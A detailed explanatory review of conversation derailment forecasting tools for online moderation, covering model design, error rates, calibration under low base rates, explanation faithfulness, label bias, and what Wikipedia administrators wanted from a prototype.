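# Explaining conversation forecasts to moderators: what they need in order to understand a flag and spot a wrong one

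## What is a conversation forecast, and why would a moderator need it explained?

Conversation forecasting is a natural language processing task in which a model follows a discussion as people write it and estimates whether some event will happen later. Much of the work concerns derailment, when a civil discussion turns into personal attacks. If the estimate is good, a human moderator can step in early.

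*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) gives a real example from a Wikipedia talk page, where editors discuss an article's wording. One editor asks what a passage refers to and suggests dating it from June 2010 to December 2011. A second editor answers that it refers to the Belgian political crisis of 2007 to 2011. The first objects that this merges two crises and asks for reliable sources. The second replies, with some sarcasm, that the first is complaining because the facts do not suit their argument. The first asks for a source again, and the second writes that nobody can "sanely claim" there were two crises. None of the six comments is outright offensive, but most readers will notice the tension rising, and the discussion later ended in a personal attack.

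A reactive tool looks for offensive comments that people have already posted, so it would find little or nothing in those six and could respond only after the attack. A forecasting tool makes a new estimate after every comment, so it might flag the conversation for a moderator after the fourth or sixth, even though nobody has broken a rule yet.

### Moderating before and after the fact

*Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (Schluger, Chang and colleagues, 2022) sorts moderation by when it happens. Reactive moderation, the most common form, responds to violations after they are posted, such as by removing the comment or banning its author. By then, people may have already read the attack. Under pre-screening, moderators approve each comment before it appears. The New York Times does this, and as of 2022 it took comments only on top stories and only for eight hours on weekdays, even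 with software to help. Proactive moderation means acting before anyone breaks a rule. It includes design choices, such as posting the rules where newcomers will see them, as well as moderators watching live discussions and reminding people to stay civil.

Watching live discussions takes a lot of time, which is a reason to automate it, and companies have tried related tools. In *New Tools to Help Community Builders Manage and Nurture Their Groups* (2021), Facebook announced a test of "Conflict Alerts", which used AI to notify group administrators of conversations that might be contentious or unhealthy. Nextdoor (2022), the neighbourhood network, introduced a pop-up reminder that used predictive technology, but it was aimed at the people writing rather than at moderators.

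### From comments to a flag

In the notation of Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, a forecasting model estimates, after the k-th comment,

P(derailment | u₁, u₂, …, u_k)

that is, the probability that the discussion will derail, given comments 1 to k and nothing after them. This number is the score, and it lies between 0 and 1. When comment k+1 arrives, the model computes a new score from the longer text. The tool compares each score with a threshold T, and when the score exceeds T it raises a flag, a suggestion that a moderator look at the discussion.

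Suppose, for illustration, that the scores for the six Belgian comments are 0.15, 0.22, 0.38, 0.61, 0.57 and 0.74. With a threshold of 0.65, the discussion is flagged at the sixth comment. With a threshold of 0.60, it is flagged at the fourth, although the model and the discussion are the same. Tests of these models usually count a discussion as a predicted derailment if its score crosses the threshold once, even if the score then falls and stays low. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, object that this makes the result very sensitive to a single odd spike.

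Researchers usually set the threshold by trying values on discussions held back from training and keeping the most accurate one. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* for their six best models, training each one five times. Of the 30 resulting thresholds, 28 were above 0.5, and the average was 0.65. They suspect that the models overestimate the risk in heated moments that later blow over. If so, a moderator who sees a score of 0.6 can't assume that six in ten such discussions go wrong.

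The way the model is trained is another reason to be careful with the number. The training data carry only one reliable label per discussion, which is whether the final comment was an attack. So the usual method gives the model everything before that comment and trains it to predict whether an attack comes next. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, point out that this differs from how the model is used, which is to predict whether any later comment will be an attack. Kim and colleagues conclude that current models in effect measure how tense a discussion is at the moment, so the probability of derailment that the tool displays may be closer to a measure of current tension than a forecast.

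Kim and colleagues want to separate estimating the risk from deciding to flag. When the risk score crosses the threshold, their system generates ten possible next replies and rescores the discussion with each one added separately. It holds back the flag if more than seven of the ten bring the score to the threshold or below. With a design like this, a moderator could reasonably ask both why the score is high and why the tool didn't wait before flagging the discussion.

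### How a model computes the score

The first model to update its forecast with every comment was CRAFT, which Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built from recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network works through a sequence one item at a time and carries along a list of numbers, its state, which it revises at each item. CRAFT stacks two of them. The lower network goes through a comment word by word:

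h_m = f(h_{m−1}, w_m)

Here w_m is the m-th word, h_{m−1} is the state before that word, and f is a function whose settings the network learns in training. The state after the last word represents the whole comment. The upper network processes the comments in order in the same way, taking each comment's final state as input, so its state after comment n encodes the discussion so far. A small classifier then turns that state into a number between 0 and 1.

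A network of this kind needs far more text than anyone has labelled. Crowdworkers had marked 4,188 discussions in the Wikipedia collection as derailing or civil, so the researchers first trained the two networks to write the next reply, using a million unlabelled Wikipedia discussions. Then they replaced the part that writes replies with the classifier and trained the result on the labelled discussions. When they skipped the first stage, the model did no better than guessing.

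This process produces lists of numbers and a final score, but nothing like a reason. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil write that neural networks are notorious for their lack of transparency, and that this kept them from analysing exactly how CRAFT handles context. They could show that the order of comments affects the model's predictions. When they shuffled the comments that came before the flagged one, the model no longer predicted derailment in roughly a fifth of the Wikipedia cases. They could not say which features of the order mattered, and they left more transparent models to future work.

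Later models replaced the recurrent networks with transformers, the design behind today's language models. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard used BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text, and fed it the whole discussion as one string with markers between comments. Tran and colleagues compared 13 models and got the best accuracy from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, after further training on labelled discussions. Kim and colleagues still treated that model as the state of the art on this task in May 2026.

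The language model receives an instruction to act as a moderator, then the transcript, then a question: will this conversation derail into a personal attack, now or at any point in the future? It has to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". The researchers do not use the answer as such. Before a language model produces a word it assigns every candidate word a raw number, called a logit, and they take the logits of those two words:

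score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If "Yes" has a logit of 2 and "No" a logit of 1, the score is about 0.73. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same score. The score comes from the first word of the language model's answer, before the model has written any reasons, and anything it writes afterwards doesn't affect the score. Its ability to write sentences therefore doesn't necessarily make it easier to question than CRAFT.

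Running such models after every comment takes a lot of computing power, and Yuan and colleagues consider large language models unsuitable for real-time moderation on busy platforms. They propose a smaller model that also learns during training to recognise what each comment does, such as complain or criticise.

The meaning of "derailment" differs slightly between datasets. In the Wikipedia dataset, it means that crowdworkers identified a personal attack. In the other main dataset, from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, it means that a moderator removed a comment for being rude or hostile, which is a somewhat broader criterion.

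### Why a forecast is harder to check

A moderator who doubts a tool's verdict on a posted comment can read the comment, and the ones around it if needed, though moderators may still disagree about whether it breaks the rule. A flag on a discussion that is still civil is a forecast of something that may never happen, so the moderator can't check it the same way.

Tran and colleagues reproduce a ChangeMyView discussion that opens with one user telling another that their "entire premise is a non sequitur". A third user asks, rather pointedly, where in everyday life memorising facts is valued. The exchange reads much like the start of the Belgian quarrel, but it ended without an attack. At the second or third comment, nobody could have proved which way either discussion would go. That is also why individual moments in a discussion have no labels, which Tran and colleagues call difficult if not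 impossible to obtain, because someone would have to judge at every comment whether the discussion was on its way to derailing.

Moderators often can't tell whether a flag was right by waiting to see what happens. Discussions have no fixed length, so an attack may come in the next minute or after a day of silence. A calm ending does not show that the score was wrong either, because even if scores were perfectly calibrated, three of every ten discussions scored 0.7 would stay civil. A false alarm is a flag on a discussion that would have stayed civil anyway. If a moderator steps in with a reminder and the discussion stays calm, nobody can tell whether the reminder worked or the flag was a false alarm, so moderators who are better at preventing attacks learn less about the tool's accuracy.

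Schluger and colleagues expect more mistakes from forecasts than from detection, since predicting the future is "inherently harder" than spotting something that has already happened. A moderator who acts on a false alarm may shut down a civil discussion, and if that happens often, people may start to hold back what they would have written. For this reason, Schluger and colleagues asked that future work emphasize transparency and explainability, so that moderators can understand a tool's suggestions and identify the erroneous ones. If moderators cannot check whether a forecast would have come true, they can only check the reasons for it.

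A score alone doesn't give moderators the reasons for a flag. In *CST*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that even for harmful messages people have already posted, an easier case than forecasting, a risk score shows moderators where to look but not what to read or how to check it. Their example is the reply "I agree.", which may endorse a call to throw someone out of a group or support the person objecting to it, depending on which message it answers.

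### Four words: transparency, explanation, faithful, plausible

From here on, transparency means information about the tool as a whole, such as its training data, error rates and threshold. For example, moderators might read on a help page that the model learned from Reddit debates and flags discussions above 0.65. An explanation is information about why the tool gave one discussion its score, such as a highlight marking the fourth Belgian comment as the one that raised the score most. A moderator with only the help page might know that a third of flags are wrong but not whether this one is.

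Explanations can themselves be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what drove the model's output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Suppose the Belgian score rose mainly because the word "political" often appeared in training discussions that went bad. A note giving that reason would be faithful, though most moderators would find it odd. A note attributing the rise to the second editor repeatedly brushing off requests for a source would be plausible but false.

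A note that is plausible but false is the dangerous kind, because it can convince a moderator to accept a flag that rests on a single word. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same argument about a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not match how the model works. They write that this may be the worst case.

The explanations that help people catch errors are not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. So if moderators do better with explanations in an experiment, that is good evidence that the explanations are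 useful but no evidence that they are faithful.

Moderators also can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it closely, because they don't already know how the model works. Somebody has to test the explanation, for example by deleting the comment it singles out and seeing whether the score falls. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) keeps the same two definitions and adds that a check is useful only if the explanation can fail it. One such check is to randomly scramble the model's learned settings. If the method still produces the same explanation, that explanation doesn't depend on what the model learned.

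Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will pass every test of faithfulness, since an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input. A method could do well enough on Wikipedia talk pages but badly on Reddit debates, so whoever runs the tool would have to test it on both.

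## How often are the flags wrong, and in what ways?

On the main public benchmark, the most accurate forecasting model flags about three in four of the discussions that go on to derail, and about one in three of those that stay civil. The share of flags that are wrong depends mostly on how rare derailment is in a moderator's community, so these two rates alone don't determine it. The researchers built the benchmark so that half of its discussions derail.

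### The 2025 benchmark

Tran and colleagues compared their 13 models on 19,578 discussions from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They paired each discussion that ended in a removal under Rule 2, which bans rudeness and hostility, with a civil one of similar length under the same original post, so that a model couldn't do well just by learning which topics go badly. They trained the models on 60% of the discussions, chose thresholds on another 20% and tested on the rest.

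Accuracy is the share of all discussions that a model calls correctly. Recall is the share of derailing discussions that it flags in time, and the false alarm rate is the share of civil ones that it flags anyway. Precision is the share of flagged discussions that do derail, which is what a moderator working through a queue of flags would notice. These are the results for five of the models, in per cent and averaged over five training runs:

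| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8 | 59.4 | 81.1 | 55.5 | +4.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6 | 67.1 | 73.4 | 36.1 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 68.8 | 73.2 | 33.2 | +1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7 | 68.8 | 76.0 | 34.6 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.0 | 69.1 | 76.1 | 34.2 | +1.8 |

CRAFT, a 2019 model, catches more derailments than any of the other 12 models, but it also flags more than half of the civil discussions. Most of the progress since then has been in reducing false alarms. When Gemma catches a derailment, it flags the conversation an average of 3.9 comments before the attack.

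Detecting an attack that has already happened is much easier than forecasting one. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) trained BART, a small language model, to identify Wikipedia discussions that derail, which they define as ending in offensive speech or a personal attack. The version given the final comment classified 95.5% of the discussions correctly, compared with 65.4% for the version without it.

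Published tests use older models than those now available. Gemma 2 9B dates from 2024, and Yuan and colleagues built their 2026 forecaster on RoBERTa, a 2019 model. Stronger language models may well make fewer errors, though it is unclear how many fewer. Some error will remain because the outcome depends on comments that nobody has written yet.

A platform might also skip the training and use a general-purpose language model. Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett (2025), in *Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?*, tested four models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2024. (They describe derailment as straying off topic through toxic remarks, but their data use the usual personal-attack and Rule 2 labels.) Recall was 86% to 94%, but precision was only 54% to 64%, which implies false alarm rates of roughly 50% to 81%. Zhang and colleagues saw the same tendency in GPT-4o,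 which flagged 73.6% of the Wikipedia discussions as derailing when only half did. University of Tsukuba's *Large Language Model Accurately Predicts Online Chat Derailments* reports that language models not trained for the task match a trained one in accuracy, but a moderator would still want to know their false alarm rate.

### Scores that fall back

Because one crossing of the threshold is enough to count as a flag, the rates above ignore what the score does afterwards. Tran and colleagues added a measure of that, which they call recovery. Take the exchange about memorising facts that opens with "non sequitur" and stays civil. Suppose two models both flag the first comment, but the score from one stays high to the end while the score from the other drops at the second comment. Both have raised a false alarm, and only the second has corrected it. The measure is

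recovery = CR/N − IR/N

N is the number of discussions in the test. CR is the number of civil discussions whose score crossed the threshold but was back below it by the end. IR is the number of discussions where the score fell back in the same way but an attack still came. For Gemma, CR/N is 8.4% and IR/N is 6.6%, a difference of +1.8 percentage points.

Gemma flags 34.2% of the civil half of the test set, so false alarms make up 17.1% of the whole set. In about half of these false alarms, the score had fallen back by the end. Correct flags make up 38% of the test set, and the score had fallen back in only about one in six of them. A drop in the score after a flag is therefore some evidence of a false alarm, though many discussions derail after a lull.

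Tran and colleagues also gave Gemma each comment without the ones before it. Recovery fell from +1.8 to −4.7, but accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 68.7%. A model can therefore do nearly as well on this benchmark by reacting to the tone of the latest comment. Gemma may still use the earlier comments when it has them, but its accuracy is poor evidence that it does.

### When few discussions derail

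Gemma's precision of 69% holds only where half of the discussions derail. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 do. The 5% is an illustration, not a measured figure. With the same rates as on the benchmark, the tool flags 76.1% of the 50, which is 38 discussions, and 34.2% of the other 950, which is 325. Of 363 flags, 38 are right, so precision is about 10%. In general, if b is the share of discussions that derail,

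precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false alarm rate)

| Share that derail | Correct flags per 1,000 discussions | False alarms per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (benchmark) | 381 | 171 | 69% |
| 20% | 152 | 274 | 36% |
| 5% | 38 | 325 | 10% |
| 1% | 8 | 339 | 2% |

For half of the flags to be correct at a 5% base rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 34% to about 4% with no loss of recall.

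Real figures for b are hard to find. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated that about 4% of comments in 97 of Reddit's most popular communities broke widely shared norms in 2020, most commonly through personal attacks. If these violations fell at random, about 35% of ten-comment discussions would contain at least one. But they probably cluster in a few bad threads, and they include things like pornographic links, so the share of discussions that derail into personal attacks is likely to be a good deal lower. The GitHub data that Yuan and colleagues used contain 202 derailed discussions and 696 civil ones, but those proportions come from a decision to sample about four civil threads for each toxic one.

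The false alarm rate can also vary from place to place. The civil discussions in the benchmark sit under the same posts as the derailed ones, so many of them are probably more heated than an average thread. A tool running on a whole forum might therefore flag a smaller share of civil discussions, although a long discussion gives the score more chances to cross the threshold. The choice of civil discussions can also greatly affect accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reached 93.8% accuracy on another set from ChangeMyView and 71.4% on Wikipedia. The civil discussions in that ChangeMyView set end with a comment that changed the original poster's mind, so the model only had to tell successful persuasion from insult.

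### What a score of 0.7 means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens: of all the discussions that get 0.7, 70% go on to derail. Calibration depends on the community, because a model trained on a set where half of the discussions derail learns scores that suit that mix. If only the mix changes, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × b / (1 − b)

A score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. If the scores are perfectly calibrated on a benchmark where half of discussions derail, the odds in a community where 5% derail are 2.33 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.12, which is a probability of 11%. A tool that displays "70% risk" there could overstate the risk by a factor of six.

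Derailing and civil discussions look different from site to site, but the correction assumes they look the same. In a code review, "this is wrong" is an ordinary remark, while in a support group it might start a quarrel. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by training RoBERTa on one site and testing it on another. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for both outcomes, and random guessing gets 50 on it. On Wikipedia discussions, RoBERTa got 61 when trained on ChangeMyView, almost the same as when trained on Wikipedia. On ChangeMyView, it got 65 when trained on ChangeMyView, 49 when trained on Wikipedia and 35 when trained on GitHub.

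A tool that flagged every discussion, or none, would get 33 on that last test. The GitHub model's scores still carried a little information about risk. On a measure of whether derailing discussions tend to score higher than civil ones, regardless of the threshold, the model got 56, where chance is 50. But the threshold chosen on GitHub was wrong for those discussions. Choosing a new one on local discussions could recover some of the loss, although a small forum may not have enough labelled discussions to do that.

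### Tension that subsides

Many false alarms come from arguments that get heated and then calm down. Olpadkar and colleagues give a Wikipedia example in which editors argue over whether to report claims of manipulated exit polls. One compares the evidence to that for the divinity of Jesus, another calls the comparison a bad example, and someone remarks that a third editor is "allergic to debate". GPT-4o predicted that the argument would derail, but it stayed civil.

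Kim and colleagues ran the first human baseline for this task to see whether people do better. Nine university students read ChangeMyView discussions one comment at a time. After each comment, they could reveal the next one or guess that the discussion would go awry. After a warm-up, each student played two rounds of ten discussions and learned after each discussion whether they had been right. The rounds covered 84 different discussions, half of which ended in an attack.

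The volunteers wrongly flagged 24.4% of the civil discussions in the first round and 15.6% in the second, while Gemma flagged 36.2% on the same sample. The volunteers' accuracy in the second round was only about as good as the model's, because they also missed more derailments, catching just 55.6%. The experiment was small. The 15.6% is seven false alarms in 45 civil discussions, so the volunteers' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. They were also students who knew that half of the discussions would go wrong, which no working moderator could assume.

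The volunteers don't seem to have been more cautious than the model. Using Gemma's score as a stand-in for tension, they flagged at an average of 0.61 and the model at 0.72. The difference was in which moments they chose. The score fell with the next comment after 61% of the model's flags, but after only 24% of the volunteers'. Part of that gap is built in, since the model flags when its own score jumps, and scores that have just jumped tend to fall back. Still, the gap is consistent with the idea that people sense when an argument is about to cool.

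Selective deferral, their method of holding back a flag when most of the simulated next replies are calm, is meant to copy this. On the full benchmark, it lowered Gemma's false alarm rate from 34.3% to 26.7% and its recall from 76.1% to 68.4%, while accuracy stayed at 70.9%. If half of the discussions derail, it misses about one more derailment for each false alarm it avoids. If 5% derail, it would avoid about 72 false alarms and miss four more derailments per 1,000 discussions. Most moderators would probably accept that, but about seven in eight flags would still be wrong.

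Much of the gain could come from raising the threshold. When Kim and colleagues picked a threshold that gave the same 26.7% false alarm rate, recall was 66.8%, so the simulations added less than two points. They chose that threshold by looking at the test answers, which no real operator could do, so the comparison puts their method at a disadvantage. On Wikipedia, the best threshold did better than deferral. The Wikipedia data contain few recoveries to anticipate, because they exclude discussions with rude comments before the final one.

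Deferring a flag worked in one thread and failed in another. In a thread about Leonardo DiCaprio's dating life, someone asks whether the previous speaker thinks people shouldn't be allowed to call him creepy. The score reached 0.65, but nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the system held back its flag. The question was genuine, and the discussion stayed civil. In a thread about God, one user tells another that their comment contributes nothing. Again nine of ten simulated replies were calm. The real reply toned down the original comment but ended with "There, that better?", and none of the simulated replies had that sarcasm. The score stayed low after that, so the system never flagged the discussion, and a moderator later removed a comment from it. The simulated replies might also serve as an explanation for moderators, if they resemble what people go on to write.

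### Discussions that simply stop

Discussions have no fixed length, a problem that Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil call the unknown horizon. If an argument is getting worse but stops without an attack because someone goes to bed or gets bored, the benchmark still counts a flag on it as a false alarm.

Nobody knows how many false alarms are of this kind, but the recovery figures suggest quite a few. In about half of Gemma's false alarms, the score was still above the threshold at the last comment the model processed. Some of those scores will be plain errors, and others will come from quarrels that ended because people stopped replying.

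Other discussions derail after only a few comments, which gives a model little evidence. When Zhang and colleagues gave their models only the first two comments of Wikipedia discussions, accuracy was 55% to 56%, barely better than chance. With four comments, it was 62% to 65%. A flag after the second comment therefore deserves more suspicion than one after the eighth, even if the score is the same.

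### Training on the last moment

The model is trained only on the state of a discussion just before its final comment, so it gets no practice judging the hard moments earlier on. If two people insult each other's reasoning at comment three and make up by comment seven, it sees the whole exchange labeled "civil" and never has to judge the discussion as it stood at comment three. Tran and colleagues say this gap is why the model overestimates risk in heated moments and why its accuracy depends so much on the threshold. Gemma's accuracy dropped from 71.0% to 67.4% with the default threshold of 0.5 instead of a tuned one.

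Researchers have tried to fix this by training on partial discussions, cutting each discussion into pieces and labeling every piece with the final outcome. Kim and colleagues report that the usual method has outperformed this one. This is probably because the friendly opening of a discussion that later goes wrong is labeled "derails", which teaches the model very little about what went wrong.

Models not trained on these data can also miss a slow build-up. Olpadkar and colleagues describe a Wikipedia discussion in which editors politely ask whether a badly printed book is a reliable source, apologise for a misunderstanding and thank each other. GPT-4o did not predict trouble, but the discussion ended in a personal attack. A moderator who relies on flags to decide what to read would probably not have opened it.

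### Labels that miss attacks

The ChangeMyView labels record which comments moderators removed, so they can miss attacks that moderators left up. Park and colleagues found that moderators in 97 large Reddit communities removed only about one in twenty violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. Those communities have very different habits, and ChangeMyView may enforce its rule against rudeness more strictly than most. But Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil warn that some of its discussions may contain toxic comments that no moderator acted on, and Zhang and colleagues chose a different dataset because they found too many missed attacks when they checked the ChangeMyView data by hand.

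If a discussion contains an insult that no moderator removed, it is labeled civil, and a flag on it counts as a false alarm. Some of the 34% may therefore be flags that a moderator would have welcomed. The labels can also make a model look better than it is. Nobody checked that every comment before the removed one was polite, so in some discussions the model gets credit for forecasting an attack when the text already contained a milder one. Crowdworkers did check the earlier comments in the Wikipedia discussions, which makes that set cleaner but less like a real forum.

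### Labels that carry bias

Human labels also carry prejudice about who sounds aggressive. Most of the evidence comes from tools that judge single texts, not from forecasts. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. The services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black". They flagged too much content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, as well as slurs that a group had reclaimed and replies that argued against hate. They also missed hateful messages that avoided the obvious words. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier findings that models associate features of African-American English with hate speech and pick up the stereotypes of human labellers.

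Newer systems also struggle with dialect. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) tested language models as judges of toxic text and found that their weakest point was agreement with humans, followed by consistency across dialects. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, 2026) tested disinformation detectors on 50 English dialects. RoBERTa, the model underlying Yuan and colleagues' forecaster, failed on dialect text, while the multilingual mDeBERTa performed well.

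The same bias could do more damage in a forecasting tool. A detector that misreads a dialect makes a mistake about one comment, but a forecasting model scores the discussion again after every comment, so it would have many chances to be wrong about people who write in that dialect. Tran and colleagues warn that their models may reflect biases in the training data, but they did not measure false alarms by dialect or group. They paired discussions under the same post, which gives some protection against bias about topics, because a thread about gay rights that derailed is matched with a civil one on the same subject. The pairing does not control for how people write, so if moderators remove comments in one dialect more readily, the model can learn to treat that dialect as a warning sign.

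## What do moderators want to know before acting on a flag?

Moderators who have tried a forecasting tool wanted to know things that a score leaves out, including whether the discussion was still going, what people were arguing about by then, who they were and who had started the argument. A tool can supply some of this quite easily, but current models can't show who started the argument.

The evidence comes from a small number of people. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's 2019 paper on CRAFT left open what moderators want from an early warning and suggested testing a prototype with them. Schluger and colleagues did this with nine Wikipedia administrators. Other evidence comes from debate forum users, who saw similar forecasts while writing replies, and from Reddit moderators, who described how they handle reports about comments already posted.

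### Nine administrators and a prototype

Wikipedia's editors elect administrators, who can block users and delete articles, and some administrators also moderate talk pages. Schluger and colleagues recruited by asking each participant to recommend others, so the nine participants may reflect one circle of acquaintances. Each interview took about an hour on Zoom. The first half covered how the administrators already work, and in the second half they tried the prototype on ongoing discussions.

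Wikipedia doesn't allow sanctions before somebody has broken a rule, so administrators have only mild measures when a discussion worries them. Some join in as an ordinary participant and steer the talk back to the article. Others leave a single neutral comment that answers each side's concerns, or remind everyone of the rules. Joining in requires knowledge of the topic and the dispute, while a reminder requires little more than a guess at which rule someone is about to break. One administrator now intervenes early less often, because editors tend to assume that an administrator who turns up is preparing to punish somebody. So a false alarm can do harm even if the moderator responds with only a friendly note.

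All nine moderators believed they could foresee trouble in at least some settings. Four were confident they could do so in any Wikipedia discussion, four only in particular kinds of discussion and without much certainty, and one only with a few topics and people they knew. Five went by what people wrote and how they wrote it, while the other four relied only on surrounding facts, such as the heading, the number of participants, and the participants' usernames and experience. Finding the discussions was a bigger problem. One administrator counted 60 to 65 discussions that were always at risk, and came across trouble mainly by skipping around or waiting for someone to ask for help.

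The prototype ran CRAFT on eight talk pages where the researchers expected conflict, including those for Donald Trump, global warming and the COVID-19 pandemic. Its Ranking View listed the live discussions by score, highest first, without flagging any. Riskier discussions appeared in darker red, and an arrow beside each score showed how much the latest comment had raised or lowered it. Clicking on a row opened the Conversation View, which showed the full discussion with each comment's author and time, and the score after that comment.

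Five of the nine said that the score and the arrow would help them find discussions at risk. One would open those with the highest scores. Another would look when the score was rising but probably not when it was falling. Skipping discussions with falling scores is reasonable but risky, because some derail after the score dips.

To test the Conversation View, the researchers picked discussions from different places in the ranking and had administrators judge them without scores, then answer the same questions again with the scores visible. The administrators mostly said that the scores matched their initial judgments. This makes the scores plausible, but the test did not compare them with how the discussions ended. Agreement also doesn't help a moderator notice when both the score and their own judgment are wrong.

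The interviewers also asked administrators whether they would monitor a discussion, and what steps they would take, if 20%, 50% or 80% of predictions of derailment came true. Derailment here meant any comment that broke a community rule, which is broader than a personal attack. The paper doesn't report the answers. Where only 5% of discussions derail, even Gemma's precision would be about 10%, half the lowest figure the administrators were asked about.

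### What the score left out

Three administrators wanted to know how old a discussion was. One said that if the last comment was more than two or three days old, the discussion was probably dead and not worth opening. The prototype already left out most inactive discussions, but its screens didn't make this clear. A line of text explaining how the tool chose discussions might have met part of the request.

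The main disagreement was over the score after the last comment, which some administrators thought was too high because nobody was likely to reply. One had seen this kind of exchange before and expected the person to "rage quit", leaving in anger without posting an attack.

The disagreement makes sense, because every discussion that CRAFT learned from had a next comment. The chance that an attack actually follows is

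P(attack comes next) = P(someone replies) × P(attack, if someone replies)

CRAFT's score estimates only the chance that a reply, if there is one, will be an attack. If the score is 0.7 and there is a 30% chance that anyone replies, the chance that someone replies with an attack is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. A moderator who knows the people involved may be much better than the model at predicting whether anyone will reply. So the administrator and the model could both have been right.

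Wikipedia also has trouble keeping its editors, so an administrator may care as much about someone leaving in anger as about an insult. Schluger and colleagues suggest that a later tool could forecast other outcomes besides antisocial comments. It would have to show which outcome it was forecasting, because a moderator might write privately to someone about to leave but post a public reminder to people about to trade insults.

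Three administrators asked for a summary of how the discussion ended up, because quarrels often stray far from the heading. In one ranking of 78 discussions, a thread about how to romanise Kim Jong-un's name had the highest score, 0.776. The heading doesn't show what had gone wrong, which an administrator would need to know to calm things down.

A moderator also needs to judge whether a tense discussion will settle down without help. Kim and colleagues' deferral system offers some evidence. When it held back a flag because most of its simulated replies were calm, the score fell with the next real comment in 83.5% of cases, compared with 55.3% after the original model's flags in general. Real replies after held-back flags more often included phrases like "would argue that" or "even if you", which allow for disagreement without a challenge, while replies after the flags that the system kept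 more often included "people like you" or "why don't you". A moderator who is unsure could therefore learn something by waiting for one more comment, though that comment may be the attack.

### Who started it?

Several administrators wanted the tool to show why a discussion might derail, down to the comment that would set it off. They were thinking of what Wikipedia editors call "civil POV pushing" (POV is short for point of view), in which someone stays polite but keeps pressing the same opinion until everyone else is worn out. Eventually another editor loses patience and swears, and a tool that looks for offensive comments would find only the swearing. One administrator said that a harsh sanction against the person who swore would be less appropriate after such provocation. Another reads the whole discussion before acting, because it isn't fair to speak to only one person if others were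 egging them on.

Schluger and colleagues advise against using current models for this. CRAFT learns which patterns of text tend to come before attacks, but not what causes them, and some of those patterns may come from bias in the training data. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), which introduced the task of predicting derailment from a civil opening, links politeness strategies in the first exchange to what happens later. It similarly warns that these correlations don't reveal causes, and that finding them would take randomised experiments.

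In the Belgian quarrel, the first editor asks for sources twice. Suppose a model has learned that repeated requests for sources often come before an attack. The requests may irritate people, or people may repeat them because the other side keeps dodging the question. The correlation would be the same either way, but in the second case a moderator who blamed the person asking would be blaming the wrong editor.

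This argument rules out using the model to settle causes or blame, but a tool can still show moderators which comment raised the score, because that is a fact about the model and researchers can compute how much each comment contributed. However, moderators may easily take such a display as a judgment of who is to blame. The Conversation View put a number beside each comment, next to its author's name. When a polite but relentless user provokes someone, the comment that raises the score most would probably be the angry reply, so the display would draw attention to the person who was provoked.

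Moderators judge causes every day without experiments, by reading back through the thread, but they often disagree. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million entries from the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities over five years and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. The disputed cases often involved behaviour where the user's intent is hard to read, such as trolling. If moderators can't agree on who was acting in bad faith, a model has no reliable labels to learn it from. A tool can still help by opening the thread at the point where the tension began to rise and leaving the judgement to the moderator.

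### Scoring people

Five of the nine administrators wanted information about the participants, such as their usernames, how long they had been on Wikipedia and what they had done before. One suggested listing the top five contributors to a discussion. They also raised the idea of summarizing how each person's comments usually score, though they called that "Big Brother territory".

Schluger and colleagues call this kind of profiling problematic. The errors of statistical models tend to fall most heavily on marginalised groups, and a running record of scores would attach those errors to particular people. Their concern is also supported by the fact that averaging over many comments cancels out random errors but not systematic ones. If a model overrates the risk of everything written in a certain dialect, the average over a hundred comments in that dialect will be about as wrong as a single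 score, but it will look much more reliable. A moderator might also see that average before reading the discussion.

Moderators are also wary of automating the use of people's identities, but that caution is harder to apply because they already look at who is involved. Four of the nine based their own forecasts entirely on who was involved and the other circumstances of a discussion. Unlike an average of model scores, a list of past warnings records decisions that a person made and can defend. The warnings may still reflect the prejudices of the people who issued them, and showing the list next to every flag would give it more weight than it has now.

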